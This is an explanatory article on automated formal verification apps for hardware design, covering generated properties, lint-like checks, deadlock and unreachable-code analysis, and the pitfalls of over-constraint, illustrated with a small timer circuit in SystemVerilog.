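# Push-Button Formal Verification Apps and Automatically Generated Properties

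## How a formal app turns a chip design into a set of proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a design behaves as it should. Chip designers use it alongside simulation, in which they feed inputs to a software model of the circuit and watch the outputs. Simulation can follow a circuit over a very long stretch of time, but it covers only the inputs that someone wrote down or a random generator produced, whereas a proof covers every possible input. However, a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and writing such statements takes training. Jasper Design Automation's *Leveraging Formal Verification Throughout the Entire Design Cycle* (2012), a slide deck from a vendor of proof tools, says an engineer typically writes five to ten such statements a day.

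A formal app generates these statements for one kind of problem and runs a proof engine on them. The textbook chapter *Formal property verification apps for specific problems* describes apps as general-purpose formal verification with a narrower focus. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, three large suppliers of chip design software, sell apps that check wiring, unknown values, register maps and unreachable code, and they advertise many of them as needing no knowledge of formal methods. If a machine can both write and check a statement, the statement might serve as a task for a restricted AI, which is confined to one technical domain, given only formal inputs and not meant to model people. Whether that works depends on how much of each statement comes from the machine.

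### Registers, clocks and a small timer

Designers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which lists the circuit's registers and the logic that computes their next values each clock cycle. A register is a group of one-bit storage cells. All registers load their next values together at a clock edge and hold them until the next edge. The bits stored at a given moment are the circuit's state. The current state and the external inputs together determine the state one cycle later. A proof tool works from a starting state, which a reset signal normally sets, and this rule for computing the next state.

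Take a small timer, a block that a processor uses to request an interrupt after a set delay. Software controls it through three registers.

| Register | Field | Software access | Value after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | `en`, 1 bit | read and write | 0 |
| CTRL | `sel`, 4 bits | read and write | 0 |
| STATUS | `done`, 1 bit | read; writing 1 clears it | 0 |
| COUNT | `count`, 10 bits | read only | none |

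The field `sel` picks one of ten delays from a table called `period`, whose entries carry the numbers 0 to 9. Say that the shortest delay is 100 cycles and the longest 1,000. Four bits can also encode the numbers 10 to 15, for which the table has no entry. A state machine with three states and a 2-bit code runs the timer:

```systemverilog
// IDLE = 00, RUN = 01, FIN = 10
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) state <= IDLE;
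  else case (state)
    IDLE:    if (en) state <= RUN;
    RUN:     if (count == 0) state <= FIN;
    FIN:     if (!en) state <= IDLE;
    default: state <= IDLE;
  endcase

always @(posedge clk)                   // no reset for count
  if (state == IDLE && en)              count <= period[sel];
  else if (state == RUN && count != 0)  count <= count - 1;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)                              done <= 0;
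  else if (state == RUN && count == 0)  done <= 1;
  else if (clear_done)                  done <= 0;
```

When software sets `en`, the timer loads the chosen delay and counts down. At zero it sets `done` and waits in FIN until software clears `en`. `clear_done` is high in any cycle when software writes a 1 to the `done` bit. COUNT has no reset, so its bits start out as X, the simulation symbol for an unknown bit value. The two-bit state code allows a fourth value, 11, which none of the three states uses; the default branch would send the machine from there back to IDLE. The interrupt output, `irq`, copies `done`. Outside the block, it goes to input 5 of the chip's interrupt controller unless test mode is on.

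The timer stores 18 bits, so it has 262,144 conceivable states, many of which it never enters. Real blocks store thousands of bits, so no tool can list their states one by one.

### Properties, assumptions and cover points

A property is a precise statement about a circuit's behaviour over time that a tool can prove or refute. Engineers often write properties as SystemVerilog assertions, such as this one for the timer:

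```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (state == RUN && count == 0) |=> done);
```

This property means that at every rising clock edge, unless reset is active, if the machine is in RUN and the count is zero, then `done` must be 1 one cycle later. The arrow `|=>` moves to the next cycle and `|->` stays in the same one, according to the assertion guide of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project. The condition to the left of the arrow triggers the property at every edge where it is true. OpenTitan's guide describes `req |-> ##2 ack` as requiring `ack` exactly two cycles after `req` goes high, but the property also requires an `ack` for every further cycle in which `req` stays high.

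An assumption, which many vendors call a constraint, restricts which inputs the tool considers. For the timer, an engineer might assume that software never writes a value above 9 to `sel`. A cover point is a situation, such as the state FIN, that the tool tries to reach or proves unreachable. An assertion is "something the solver will try to make false", according to YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog*, part of the documentation for the open-source proof tool SymbiYosys.

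When the tool finds a sequence of inputs that makes a property fail, it shows that sequence, called a counterexample, as a waveform. Suppose the last two branches of the timer code were in the opposite order. The tool would return a waveform in which software writes 1 to STATUS in the same cycle that the count is zero. The clear takes priority, so `done` stays 0 and the processor never gets its interrupt. A simulation would find this bug only if a test happened to write to STATUS in that cycle.

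YosysHQ (2026) shows the output of such a run on a 16-word buffer. With the logic that handles reads from an empty buffer switched off, the tool took two seconds to find a trace in which a read arrives in the first clock cycle. The read address advances without the write address, and the buffer's word count no longer matches the distance between the two.

### Proven, refuted, or neither

A refuted property is easy to check because an engineer can look at the waveform and judge whether those inputs could occur. Proving a property takes more work. The simplest method is bounded model checking, which *Introduction to ASIC Formal Verification* (Peters, 2026) defines as showing that a model never violates its properties for N time steps. The tool makes N copies of the next-state logic and feeds the output of each copy into the next. It sets the first copy to the reset state and requires the property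 to fail at some step in the chain. These conditions form one logical formula, and a SAT solver searches for inputs that make it true. Any inputs it finds are a counterexample. If none exist, the property holds for N cycles but could still fail later.

The effect of limiting search depth depends on the circuit. SymbiYosys searches 20 cycles deep by default, but with the assumption about `sel` in place, every countdown on the timer takes at least 100 cycles. A 20-cycle search therefore ends before the count reaches zero, and the assertion about `done` would pass even if the designer had forgotten to set `done`. SymbiYosys would also report a cover point on FIN as not reached, although the timer enters that state in every normal run.

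Induction removes the bound. The tool first checks the early cycles as before, which is the base case. For the induction step, it starts from any state, including states the circuit can't reach, assumes the property has held for k cycles, and checks whether the property can fail in the next. If it can't, the property holds in every cycle. The tool proves "The state code is never 11" immediately, because no branch of the timer's code writes 11.

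The property "In RUN, the count never exceeds 1,000" is also true under the assumption about `sel`, but its induction step fails. The tool can start from a state in which `sel` already holds 12, and the next load then gives the count an arbitrary value. The real timer never reaches that state, but the property alone does not rule it out. YosysHQ's tool can report UNKNOWN in such a case. An engineer can usually repair the proof by adding a helper property, in this case that `sel` never exceeds 9. Induction can prove the helper on its own and then use it to prove the original property. Other algorithms find such helper properties automatically, including IC3, which SymbiYosys offers through a different engine, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Libre-Chip.

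A property can also pass vacuously, which means it holds only because the condition that triggers it never occurs. For example, if an engineer assumes that software never sets `en`, the timer never leaves IDLE and nothing triggers the assertion about `done`. Such over-constraint can hide real bugs. A cover point on the triggering condition exposes the problem, because the tool will report that it cannot reach the condition. OpenTitan's scripts for Synopsys' tool count proven, vacuous, covered and failing properties separately for each block, so readers of the report can distinguish vacuous passes from real proofs.

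### From design files to a report

An app automates this machinery by reading the design, filling in property templates, running the proofs and reporting the results. Inputs other than the RTL vary by app. In the flow charts of *Bridging the Gap*, a Synopsys presentation by Raheja, Gupta and Migliorin (2025), the automatic-check app takes only the design and constraints. The connectivity app also takes a spreadsheet of connections. The app for unknown values takes a list of places where an X may enter and places to watch for it, and the coverage app takes the coverage database from earlier simulation runs.

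The app then looks for places in the compiled design where a template fits. One common template says that whenever the circuit reads an array, the index must be smaller than the number of entries. The timer reads `period` when it is idle and `en` is set, so the app writes:

```systemverilog
(state == IDLE && en) |-> (sel < 10)
```

A linter, a program that checks code without exploring how the circuit runs, could only point out that a 4-bit index is wide enough to overshoot a table of ten. Jim Hogan, an investor who then sat on the board of the formal tool vendor OneSpin, draws this contrast with an array of 47 elements. As Hogan (2016), in *16 Formal Apps that make Formal easy for us non-Formal engineers*, tells it, the linter flags the index as a possible error, whereas the app flags it only if the circuit can really drive the index too high, and supplies a waveform as evidence. (Hogan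 has the app look for values "greater than 47". In an array numbered from 0, index 47 is already out of range, and a template with that slip in it would let the bug through.)

Generated properties go to the same sort of engine as hand-written ones. Siemens' product fact sheet *Questa Formal Verification* describes a breadth-first search through all possible input sequences, which finds the shortest counterexamples first. According to Cadence's *Jasper RTL Apps*, the company uses machine learning to select and tune solvers. Knowing the type of problem in advance also helps. Synopsys' connectivity app, for example, automatically leaves out logic unrelated to the path under test, which helps it handle a whole chip.

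The form of the report depends on the problem. By 2012, Cadence's connectivity app was writing results back into the user's spreadsheet. Cadence's *Jasper UNR App*, which looks for code that can never run, produces a database of unreachable points for people to review before they merge the accepted ones into their coverage figures. Cadence's *Jasper Superlint App* keeps waivers from one run to the next. A waiver records a person's decision to accept a reported violation or coverage gap.

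### Where the idea of correct behaviour comes from

In every app, the RTL supplies signal names and the places where a template applies, but it does not necessarily define correct behaviour. That definition comes from the generated property's source of intent, which is either general rules, a table written by people, or the design itself.

General rules are the ones that nearly every circuit should obey. An index should stay inside its array, a sum should fit its register, and a state machine should not lock up. The vendor writes these rules once and ships them with the app. The app gets the property `sel < 10` by applying the array rule to the table in the RTL, which has 10 entries.

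No general rule can settle where the timer's interrupt should go. Somebody has to enter a row in a connection table that gives the source `irq`, the destination `intc_in[5]` and the condition that test mode is off. From that row the app writes:

```systemverilog
!test_mode |-> (intc_in[5] == irq)
```

If the designer had wired the interrupt to input 6 instead, the RTL would be just as consistent, and an app that read only the RTL would find nothing to report. Similarly, the RTL shows that writing 1 to `done` clears it, but only the register map shows that programmers expect this. The register map is a table of the registers that software can access, with their addresses, fields, reset values and access rules.

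"Generated from structure" is therefore only partly true of connectivity and register apps, as the vendors' own descriptions show. According to the Siemens fact sheet, the app builds its properties from RTL analysis and a high-level specification of design intent. Siemens' *Questa Check Connect* lists a spreadsheet as an input alongside the RTL, and Siemens' *Questa Check Register* takes a register description in CSV or in IP-XACT, a standard file format for describing chip components. The register app's page claims that users need no knowledge of property languages. That may well be right, but it doesn't address who decided what the properties should require.

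Synopsys' advice on adoption has a similar gap. Raheja and colleagues put connectivity checking among the low-effort apps and register validation one step later, but they measure effort by the formal expertise and testbench an app requires and don't count the labour of writing a correct table.

An app can also infer properties from the design's code or from recorded simulation runs, though Hogan warns that an error in either may end up in the property.

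### Product names

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer similar versions of the five kinds of app that matter most here. The names below come from Cadence's page on its Jasper apps, Synopsys' *Leading Formal Innovations* and Siemens' product pages, including *Questa Inspect* and *Questa Increase Coverage*. Siemens has renamed all its apps, but much of the literature uses the earlier names, which are given in brackets.

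| Problem | Source of intent | Cadence Jasper | Synopsys VC Formal | Siemens Questa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common coding errors | General rules | Superlint | Automatic Extracted Properties (AEP) | Inspect (AutoCheck) |
| Code that can never run | General rules | Coverage Unreachability (UNR) | Formal Coverage Analyzer (FCA) | Increase Coverage (CoverCheck) |
| Unknown values | General rules, with entry and observation points that people can set | X-Propagation Verification | Formal X-Propagation Verification (FXP) | Check X (X-Check) |
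| Wiring | Connection table | Connectivity Verification | Connectivity Checking (CC) | Check Connect (Connectivity Check) |
| Register access | Register map | Control and Status Register | Formal Register Verification (FRV) | Check Register (Register Check) |

The Siemens column may change again, because Siemens' *Questa One SFV* (2025) describes one package that combines 20 older products, including the former OneSpin line.

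### How apps arose

It is not clear who sold the first formal app. Hogan credits Real Intent, which in 2007 announced an app for signals that cross between differently clocked parts of a chip. But in *Webinar Report*, Goering (2012) quotes the Cadence engineer Joerg Mueller as dating Cadence's connectivity app to 2005. Both men had commercial ties, and neither offered documents to support his claim. They may also have meant different things by "app". The word became popular later, which Hogan credits to Jasper.

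Mueller defined an app as something that addresses one focused, high-value problem that formal methods solve more efficiently than simulation, and that greatly reduces the need to write properties by generating them or supplying them ready-made. The industry has largely kept this definition, and a 2015 course on Verification Academy, the training site that Siemens now runs, uses nearly the same words. The two definitions are not independent, since Joe Hupcey, who presented the 2012 webinar with Mueller while at Cadence, also taught the course's introduction.

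Over the following years, the large vendors built or bought their present sets of apps. Mentor Graphics introduced AutoCheck and CoverCheck (McManus, *Mentor Graphics addresses formal verification with Questa*). Cadence acquired Jasper in 2014 and added Superlint in 2017, promising up to 80 percent fewer late changes to the RTL (Cadence, 2017). Siemens acquired Mentor in 2017 and OneSpin in 2021.

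By February 2016 Hogan could list 16 kinds of app. Besides the five in the table above, he includes apps for clock crossings, power switching, recovery from hardware faults, security, data transport, bus protocols, arithmetic precision and the comparison of two versions of a design, along with two that help engineers produce assertions. The sixteenth is a marketplace for third-party apps, which he concedes is a business model and not an app. He says a register check that takes weeks by hand takes an hour or two with an app, and that checking 1,000 connections with an app also takes an hour or two. He cites no measurements for these figures, and as a OneSpin board member he had an interest in reporting large savings.

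Other apps on the list also depend on people, as the connectivity and register apps do. Hogan's data transport app needs rules that an engineer draws from the chip's specification, and someone has to specify which registers hold secrets for his security app. Siemens has since added a toolkit that lets AI agents call Questa One's functions and run verification tasks, according to SemiWiki's *Siemens Reveals Agentic Questa*.

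## Automatic checks that need only the design code

Siemens' AutoCheck, Synopsys' Automatic Extracted Properties and Cadence's Superlint, which also contains an ordinary linter, require the least user input of the formal apps. They take the RTL and little else, and their properties come from general rules. The idea is older than these names. A post on Siemens' blog describes an "automatic formal check" in an earlier tool, 0-In Formal 3.0, which came with predefined rules for engineers who were not yet ready to write properties themselves.

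### The main templates

The vendors' lists of checks overlap heavily. Synopsys' summary of its app and Hardee's Cadence white paper, *Choosing the Right Superlinting Technology for Early RTL Code Signoff*, both include array bounds, arithmetic overflow, bus conflicts and case statements. Hardee and Siemens also list state-machine deadlock, which Synopsys' summary omits. The array and overflow examples below come from Smith's (2023) training slides, *What Can Formal Do For Me?*, which show each piece of code next to the property an app would generate.

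| Check | Code that triggers it | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Array index | A write to `array[address]` when `write` is high; the array has 4 entries | When `write` is high, `address < 4` |
| Arithmetic overflow | `sum <= sum + address`; `sum` has 4 bits | `sum + address < 16` |
| Conflicting drivers | Two sources that drive one bus, with enable signals `en_a` and `en_b` | `!(en_a && en_b)` |
| Full case | A `case` on `x` with branches `a` and `b` that the designer has marked as complete | `x` always equals `a` or `b` |
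| Parallel case | The same statement, with branches that the designer has marked as exclusive | `x` never equals both `a` and `b` |
| State-machine deadlock | A register that holds the state of a state machine | The machine can always leave each state |

The overflow rule has more legitimate exceptions than the array rule because many counters wrap around on purpose. The timer's counter does not wrap, since it subtracts 1 only when the count is not zero, so a check for results below zero passes immediately.

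A designer can mark a case statement as full (the branches cover every value that will occur) or parallel (no two branches match at once). The synthesis tool, which turns RTL into gates, then leaves out the logic for other situations. OneSpin's *Operational checks for standard coding problems* explains that the older way of marking uses special comments that have no effect on simulation. If the designer is wrong, the simulated circuit and the manufactured one can behave differently. SystemVerilog's keyword `unique` marks the statement as both full and parallel and requires the simulator to warn when a test violates either condition, but the violation goes unnoticed if no test triggers it. The app's two case checks search all possible inputs for a violation.

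The timer's case statement has a default branch, so it is full as it stands. Suppose the designer deleted that branch and wrote `unique case` to save a few gates. The app would then generate the property that `state` is never 11, which induction proves immediately. (Smith's slide shortens the two properties to `c1 | c2` and `!(c1 & c2)`, where `c1` and `c2` are the branch values. These are correct only while the selector is 1.)

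### Deadlock and ordinary waiting

Deadlock is harder to define than a bad index, because a state machine that stays in one state may just be waiting. *Using Formal to Prevent Deadlocks*, by Ayari, Eslinger and Hupcey, then at Mentor, distinguishes a state that the machine can never leave from one in which it can stay for as long as the inputs don't trigger an exit. Mentor's property checker tests for both.

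In SystemVerilog, an engineer can write `s_eventually (state != FIN)`, which requires the machine to be outside FIN at some later point on every run. The timer fails this check. If software never clears `en`, the machine stays in FIN forever, as the designer intended. The weaker requirement is that wherever the machine has got to, some sequence of inputs would take it out of FIN. SystemVerilog assertions can't express this. Computation tree logic, an academic language, can:

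```
AG EF (state != FIN)
```

`AG` means "in every reachable state" and `EF` means "some possible future leads to". The three states of the timer give these results:

| State | Leaves on every run? | Can always leave? |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | No, software may never set `en` | Yes |
| RUN | Yes, the count reaches zero | Yes |
| FIN | No, software may never clear `en` | Yes |

Now suppose the timer counts down in twos and one entry in `period` is odd. The count runs 5, 3, 1 and then wraps round to 1,023, so it never reaches zero. RUN fails both checks, and the timer is truly stuck. Ayari and colleagues give a similar example, in which a machine waits for a counter to reach zero but only adds even numbers to it.

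A reset would free the timer even then, so the engineer has to assume that reset stays inactive. Otherwise, the tool will treat a reset as a valid way to free the timer and report no failure. This assumption exposes a failure, whereas extra assumptions usually make failures disappear.

Deadlock proofs can also take too long to finish. Haridas, Rastogi and Timmapur describe such a case at Intel in *Enabling high quality design sign-off with Jasper structural and auto formal checks*. The proof of Superlint's deadlock property for one state machine did not finish, so the team replaced "eventually leaves state 8" with "leaves state 8 within 100 cycles". The new property ran faster and failed, and the team concluded that the state machine had a real hang. Their account supports this, but the failure alone does not prove it. The timer would also fail a 100-cycle limit on RUN because of its 1,000-cycle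 delay, even with nothing wrong in the design.

### What lint does differently

Unlike a linter, an app explores how the circuit runs, and Smith's array example shows the difference this makes. The code accesses a four-entry array with three different indices. The first is an 8-bit address, which can exceed 3. The second is an integer that holds the address shifted right by six places, which leaves two bits, so it can never exceed 3. Nothing in the code drives the third, so it may go out of range. A linter that only compares widths would flag all three. An app proves the second safe and produces a failing trace for the first.

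OneSpin, in advertising a competing app, says lint hides real errors of this sort among many similar warnings. The complaint is fair, but formal checks also raise false alarms, because a proof tool treats every input as possible until someone excludes it, including inputs that the neighbouring block never sends. Haridas and colleagues repeatedly ran the proofs, examined the failures and added assumptions to remove the false ones.

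Linters also check things that a proof cannot. Hardee's list of lint checks includes naming conventions, file format and coding style, which don't affect how the circuit behaves. Linters are also fast. In DeepChip's *OneSpin extensible ABV plus formal linting is the Best of 2020 #4c* (2021), a collection of user comments, one anonymous engineer reports a split of 95 percent ordinary lint and 5 percent formal because of the runtimes.

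Vendors have started to combine linting with formal analysis. Cadence says Superlint uses formal analysis to reduce noise in its lint results. Slides from Siemens show a "Lint Confirm" flow in which a formal check establishes whether a lint warning describes a real problem. They also show a flow that repairs lint violations automatically and then checks that the old and new code are equivalent. A strict equivalence check suits style repairs, but it would reject many bug fixes because they are meant to change the circuit's behaviour.

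### The timer's index, and two ways to fix it

Software can write any of 16 values to `sel`, but `period` has only ten entries, so the app generates the property from the first section:

```systemverilog
(state == IDLE && en) |-> (sel < 10)
```

The tool refutes it almost at once. A typical counterexample starts just after reset:

| Cycle | Software | `state` | `en` | `sel` | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
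| 1 | Writes `en` = 1 and `sel` = 12 to CTRL | IDLE | 0 | 0 | The property holds, since `en` is 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | IDLE | 1 | 12 | The timer reads `period[12]` and the property fails |
| 3 | Nothing | RUN | 1 | 12 | The count has no defined value |

According to OneSpin, a VHDL simulator must stop with a fatal error on such a read, a Verilog simulator returns X and continues, and the manufactured circuit does whatever the synthesis tool happened to build. On the timer, this could mean any delay up to 1,023 cycles. A simulation could find the bug too, but only if a test wrote a value from 10 to 15 and then checked the delay, which someone writing tests from the timer's manual has no reason to do.

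One remedy is to clamp the index in hardware:

```systemverilog
wire [3:0] idx = (sel < 10) ? sel : 9;
// the timer now loads period[idx] instead of period[sel]
```

The app now generates `idx < 10` for the same table read. This property holds in every state, reachable or not, so the proof is trivial and depends on no assumption about software. The clamp adds a few gates, and the designer has to choose which entry an out-of-range index reads. With this clamp, a program that writes 12 by mistake gets the 1,000-cycle delay and no warning. Clamping to entry 0 would give it 100 cycles instead and pass the same check, so the app can't determine which choice is better.

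The other remedy leaves the circuit alone and adds an assumption about what software writes:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) write_ctrl |-> (wdata_sel < 10));
```

Here `write_ctrl` is high when software writes to CTRL, and `wdata_sel` holds the four bits meant for `sel`. The original property now passes, but nothing on the chip enforces the assumption, so driver developers must know and respect the limit. A simulator checks the assumption only against the writes its tests make.

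It also matters where the assumption applies. If the engineer assumed `sel < 10` for the register itself, the tool would skip every case where faulty hardware put a 12 there after software had written a legal value. The proof would then pass despite the fault.

For a register that any software can write, the clamp is usually better because the proof then covers the chip as built. An assumption is more reasonable when another block on the same chip supplies the value, since engineers can prove the assumption as a property of that block.

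### What the rules leave out

The property `sel < 10` for the timer came from the vendor's array rule, so nobody had to write it. The same rule works just as well on a network switch or a graphics processor, because designers almost never intend to read a table entry that does not exist. Case checks need a little more from the designer, who has to write `unique` or one of the special comments before there is a claim to test. But the designer writes it for the synthesis tool anyway, so getting the property takes no extra work.

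Rules that apply to nearly every design can't test much of what a particular design is supposed to do. The first section described a version of the timer in which a write to STATUS at the wrong moment erases `done`, so the processor never gets its interrupt. That version passes every check in the table of templates, as do a timer that sets `done` ten cycles early and one whose table holds the ten delays in the wrong order. All three index their tables correctly, overflow nothing and never lock up. Detecting their errors requires knowing that the block is a timer and what delays its users expect.

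### Results from users

*Using Formal Applications to Create Pristine IPs*, by Burns, Crutchfield and colleagues, has the most detailed public figures, from an AutoCheck run at the chip maker Cypress. The run took 72 minutes and 8 GB of memory, but the paper does not give the size of the block.

| Check | Places checked | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Array index out of range | 489 | 0 |
| State-machine deadlock | 388 | 0 |
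| State-machine livelock (endless movement within a group of states) | 388 | 0 |
| Bus conflicts and undriven buses | 6 | 6 |
| Full and parallel case | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic overflow | Off | Off |
| Unresolved starting values | 9,067 | 9,067 |
| Unreachable code blocks | 8,680 | 1,690 |
| All other checks | 405,848 | 254 |
| Total | 424,866 | 11,017 |

The checks for array indices, state machines and buses make up about 0.3 percent of the total. Much of the rest is closer to lint, such as looking for unused ports. Nearly 98 percent of the findings concern starting values or unreachable code. The app reported all 9,067 starting values it examined, which looks more like an incomplete reset setup than thousands of separate bugs, though Burns and colleagues don't explain it. They had already proven the block in earlier use and report that AutoCheck raised no major issue they did not already understand.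 The run is therefore decent evidence of how much output the app produces on a sound design, but we can learn little from it about how many bugs the app would find in a new one.

Haridas and colleagues report that Superlint's structural checks found two bugs in new Intel code. Its automatic formal checks found two deadlocks that would have been hard to reach in simulation, along with some further deadlocks and dead code. One hang, which the team's existing tests had missed, occurred only if a pointer exceeded 5 in the same cycle that a data transfer restarted. The verification team later found no bugs in a new clock-management feature that the designers had cleaned up with Superlint. The paper doesn't give design sizes or the number of checks or false alarms, so readers can't work out how much effort each bug took to find.

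The only broad figures on false alarms are weak. DeepChip's *Real Intent's AutoFormal formal linting makes Best of 2019 #3d* (2020) compiles comments from anonymous users, nearly all customers who preferred Real Intent's product. It gives Superlint, AutoCheck and a Synopsys tool a "signal to noise" of 40 to 80 percent on blocks of up to 800,000 gates, in runs of 11 to 15 hours. It gives Real Intent's tool 80 to 97 percent on blocks of up to 5 million gates. The page does not define "signal to noise", which presumably means the share of reports worth acting on.

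One user had to review more than 100,000 errors and warnings from formal checks, many of them caused by single mistakes that set off many failures. In one comparison, Real Intent's tool reported one primary error and nine consequences, while a rival tool reported ten errors. Another user needed about a day to install Real Intent's tool and set up the first design, and an hour to set up the next. The tool identifies clocks and resets automatically, and the user then reviews them. An engineer who used OneSpin's app to look for registers stuck at one value told DeepChip that it had found something on every project, usually a real problem but sometimes code left over from an earlier design. The app also occasionally reported false failures, including one from a loop whose behaviour depended on signal timing, which the app does not model.

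## Finding code that can never run

In Cypress' AutoCheck run, 1,690 of the findings were blocks of code that no input could activate. Verification teams often encounter such code late in a project, when they measure how much of the design their simulations exercised and find lines that never ran. An unreachability app identifies which of those lines can never run.

### Code coverage and its last few percent

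Code coverage is the share of a design's code that a set of simulation tests has exercised. Simulators measure it automatically and in several ways. Mentor Graphics' *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015), a conference tutorial, explains the main ones, which look like this on the timer:

| Measure | What the tests must do | Example from the timer |
|---|---|---|
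| Statement | Run each statement | Run `done <= 1` |
| Branch | Take each branch of every `if` and `case` | Take the default branch |
| Condition | Give each part of a condition both values | See `en` at 0 and at 1 while the timer is idle |
| Toggle | Switch each bit from 0 to 1 and back | Use a delay of at least 512 cycles, to set the top bit of `count` |
| State machine | Visit each state and make each transition | Go from RUN to FIN |

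A design with full coverage can still contain errors. *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage* (Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi) shows a state machine that reaches 100 percent coverage although it stays in one state for longer than its specification allows. The version of the timer with the `done` branches in the wrong order could also reach 100 percent, since ordinary tests run all its live code without clearing `done` in the one cycle where the order matters. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in testing, because a line that no test has run could contain any error.

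The first tests raise coverage quickly, and later ones add little. Cadence puts the slowdown somewhere between 70 and 95 percent coverage. For every point still uncovered, an engineer has to find out whether the tests are too weak or the point is unreachable. *Ironic But Effective* notes that only formal verification can prove a cover point unreachable, since in simulation the next test might always hit it.

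Slides by Burns and colleagues describe the manual routine at Cypress. Engineers wrote tests, reviewed the coverage, asked the block's owner about the gaps, recorded exclusions (which tell the simulator to leave points out of the coverage figure) and wrote more tests. They repeated this when the code changed. Mentor Graphics cites a customer's 2011 paper in which one design took 270 person-weeks of waiver analysis, or deciding which gaps mattered, and 180 of writing missing tests. Coverage was still among the five biggest verification challenges in Synopsys' 2023 user survey, according to *The Journey of Coverage Closure* (Reddy, 2024).

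### From an uncovered point to an exclusion

Cadence's UNR, Synopsys' FCA and Siemens' CoverCheck follow much the same steps. The app first reads the RTL and the simulator's coverage database and drops every point that a test has already hit. It can run without the database, before any tests exist, but then it must examine every point. Mentor Graphics reports that on a 60,000-line design at the electronics company Thales, a quick run took 30 minutes without the database and 20 minutes with it.

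The app then turns each remaining point into a cover point. For the timer's default branch, it writes something like this:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) !rst && state == 2'b11);
```

The proof engine looks for inputs that lead from reset to this situation. If it finds some, it shows them as a waveform, which an engineer can use to write the missing test. If it proves that none exist, the point is unreachable. If it runs out of time or reaches its search limit first, the point stays undecided. Only a proof justifies an exclusion. For example, excluding FIN because a 20-cycle search failed to reach it would discard a reachable state.

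The waveforms also need care, because they cannot always be reproduced in simulation. *Shaping Formal Traces without Constraints* (Goldberg, Maggiore and Simpson, 2012) describes using a Cadence tool on a network processor at Ubicom. For one uncovered line in an encryption block, the tool produced a waveform that depended on an arbitrary value in an uninitialised register, and the team could not reproduce it in simulation. They took the timing of the block's start and done signals from an existing test and wrote a cover point that required both this timing and the missing internal value. The tool then found input data that would produce that value, so the team did not have to work backwards through the encryption by hand.

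Finally, the app writes the unreachable points to an exclusion file, and the simulator recalculates the coverage without them. In a bus controller from Mentor Graphics' tutorial, the tests had covered 93 of 98 statements and 4 of 5 state-machine transitions. The app excluded the other five statements and one transition, which raised both figures to 100 percent without any new tests. Exclusion files can be long. Yang (2022) added one with 1,118 lines for a single OpenTitan block in *[sysrst_ctrl, dv] Add UNR exclusions*.

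### A dead branch and a miswired enable

No test can cover the timer's default branch, which runs only when the state code is 11. Reset sets the code to 00 and no branch writes 11, so induction from reset proves that the default branch never runs.

Designers include unreachable branches like this one deliberately, because a real chip can do things that the RTL does not describe. If radiation flipped a stored bit and left the machine in state 11, the default branch would return it to IDLE. Excluding the branch removes it from the coverage figure but does not change the circuit. *Can Formal Outsmart Synthesis* proposes saving gates by commenting out lines that FCA has proven unreachable. In the timer, that would remove the branch that returns the machine from 11 to IDLE.

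Now suppose that the engineer who builds the timer into the chip ties its `en` input to 0 as a placeholder and forgets to connect it to the CTRL register. The machine can enter RUN only from IDLE with `en` at 1, so it never starts. The timer's code contains ten assignments. With `en` connected, one of them is unreachable, and with `en` tied to 0, seven are:

| Assignments | `en` connected | `en` tied to 0 |
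|---|---|---|
| Default branch | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| IDLE to RUN, RUN to FIN, FIN to IDLE | Reachable | Unreachable |
| Loading `count` and counting down | Reachable | Unreachable |
| Setting `done` | Reachable | Unreachable |
| Two resets, and clearing `done` | Reachable | Reachable |

All seven proofs are correct, but the app gives the dead timer the same status as the harmless default branch. If the team accepts the whole list, coverage rises to 100 percent even though the timer can't count.

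A debugger can trace the six new entries back to the constant 0 on `en`, but it can't show whether the constant is intentional. Designers might tie `en` to 0 on purpose in a chip that doesn't use the timer. Mentor Graphics' tutorial describes a similar case, a register that cannot toggle because of stuck signals, and attributes it to "either configuration or a bug in the design". Deciding which it is requires knowing what the chip is for, so teams have people review exclusions.

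### When an assumption makes live code look dead

An unreachability proof covers only the inputs that the assumptions allow. If an assumption rules out something that can really happen, code that depends on it looks unreachable. The same over-constraint can make an assertion pass vacuously, but here it also hides a missing test once the code is excluded from coverage.

For example, the team might first assume that software never writes a value above 9 to the timer's `sel` field, then decide to clamp the index in hardware as well, but leave the assumption in the app's setup.

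Under the assumption, the timer never uses the fallback value in the clamp, `(sel < 10) ? sel : 9`, so the app excludes it from coverage. If the designer had mistyped the 9 as 15, a program that wrote 12 to `sel` would make the timer read a table entry that doesn't exist. The coverage report would have shown that no test writes such a value, but the exclusion removed the fallback from the report. The automatic array check would still pass if it ran under the same assumption.

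The safest precaution is to run the app with no assumptions. Assumptions only remove behaviour, so a point that is unreachable without them is still unreachable with them. Goldberg and colleagues did this even for blocks that already had assumptions, and specified only the clocks and the reset state. Of 967 uncovered blocks of code, the tool proved 579 unreachable. The team reviewed these to rule out design bugs and found only default statements and code that the chosen mode of operation did not use.

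Without assumptions, however, the tool can miss unreachable code. Ubicom's designers judged, without a proof, that another 346 blocks were unreachable, and only 42 needed new tests. Some of the 346 were probably code that the rest of the chip never activates, which a tool without assumptions has to treat as reachable. Others may have been `if` statements with no `else`, which the tool could not check at the time.

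A team that needs assumptions can run the app twice and compare the results. *Coverage Driven Signoff with Formal Verification on Power Management IPs*, by Wang and Chen, describes this method at the chip maker AMD. The first run uses no assumptions, so the code it finds unreachable is dead under any conditions, and the designer reviews it. The second run uses all the assumptions, so any newly unreachable point must be unreachable because of them. On a block that controls resets, the tool covered 736 line and toggle points but left 70 lines and 56 toggles uncovered. The team examined all the uncovered items and found no gap in its verification.

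Wang and Chen conclude that the review "completely eliminated any possibilities of over-constraints", but that claim is too strong. An assumption can rule out a particular combination of events and still leave every line reachable. For example, an engineer might assume that software never clears `done` in the cycle when the count is zero. Every part of the timer except the default branch can still run, so the comparison finds nothing, yet the assumption hides the bug in the version with swapped branches.

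AMD also used its assumptions as checks in simulations of the surrounding design. Such a check could catch the bad assumption about `done`, but only if a test clears `done` in that cycle.

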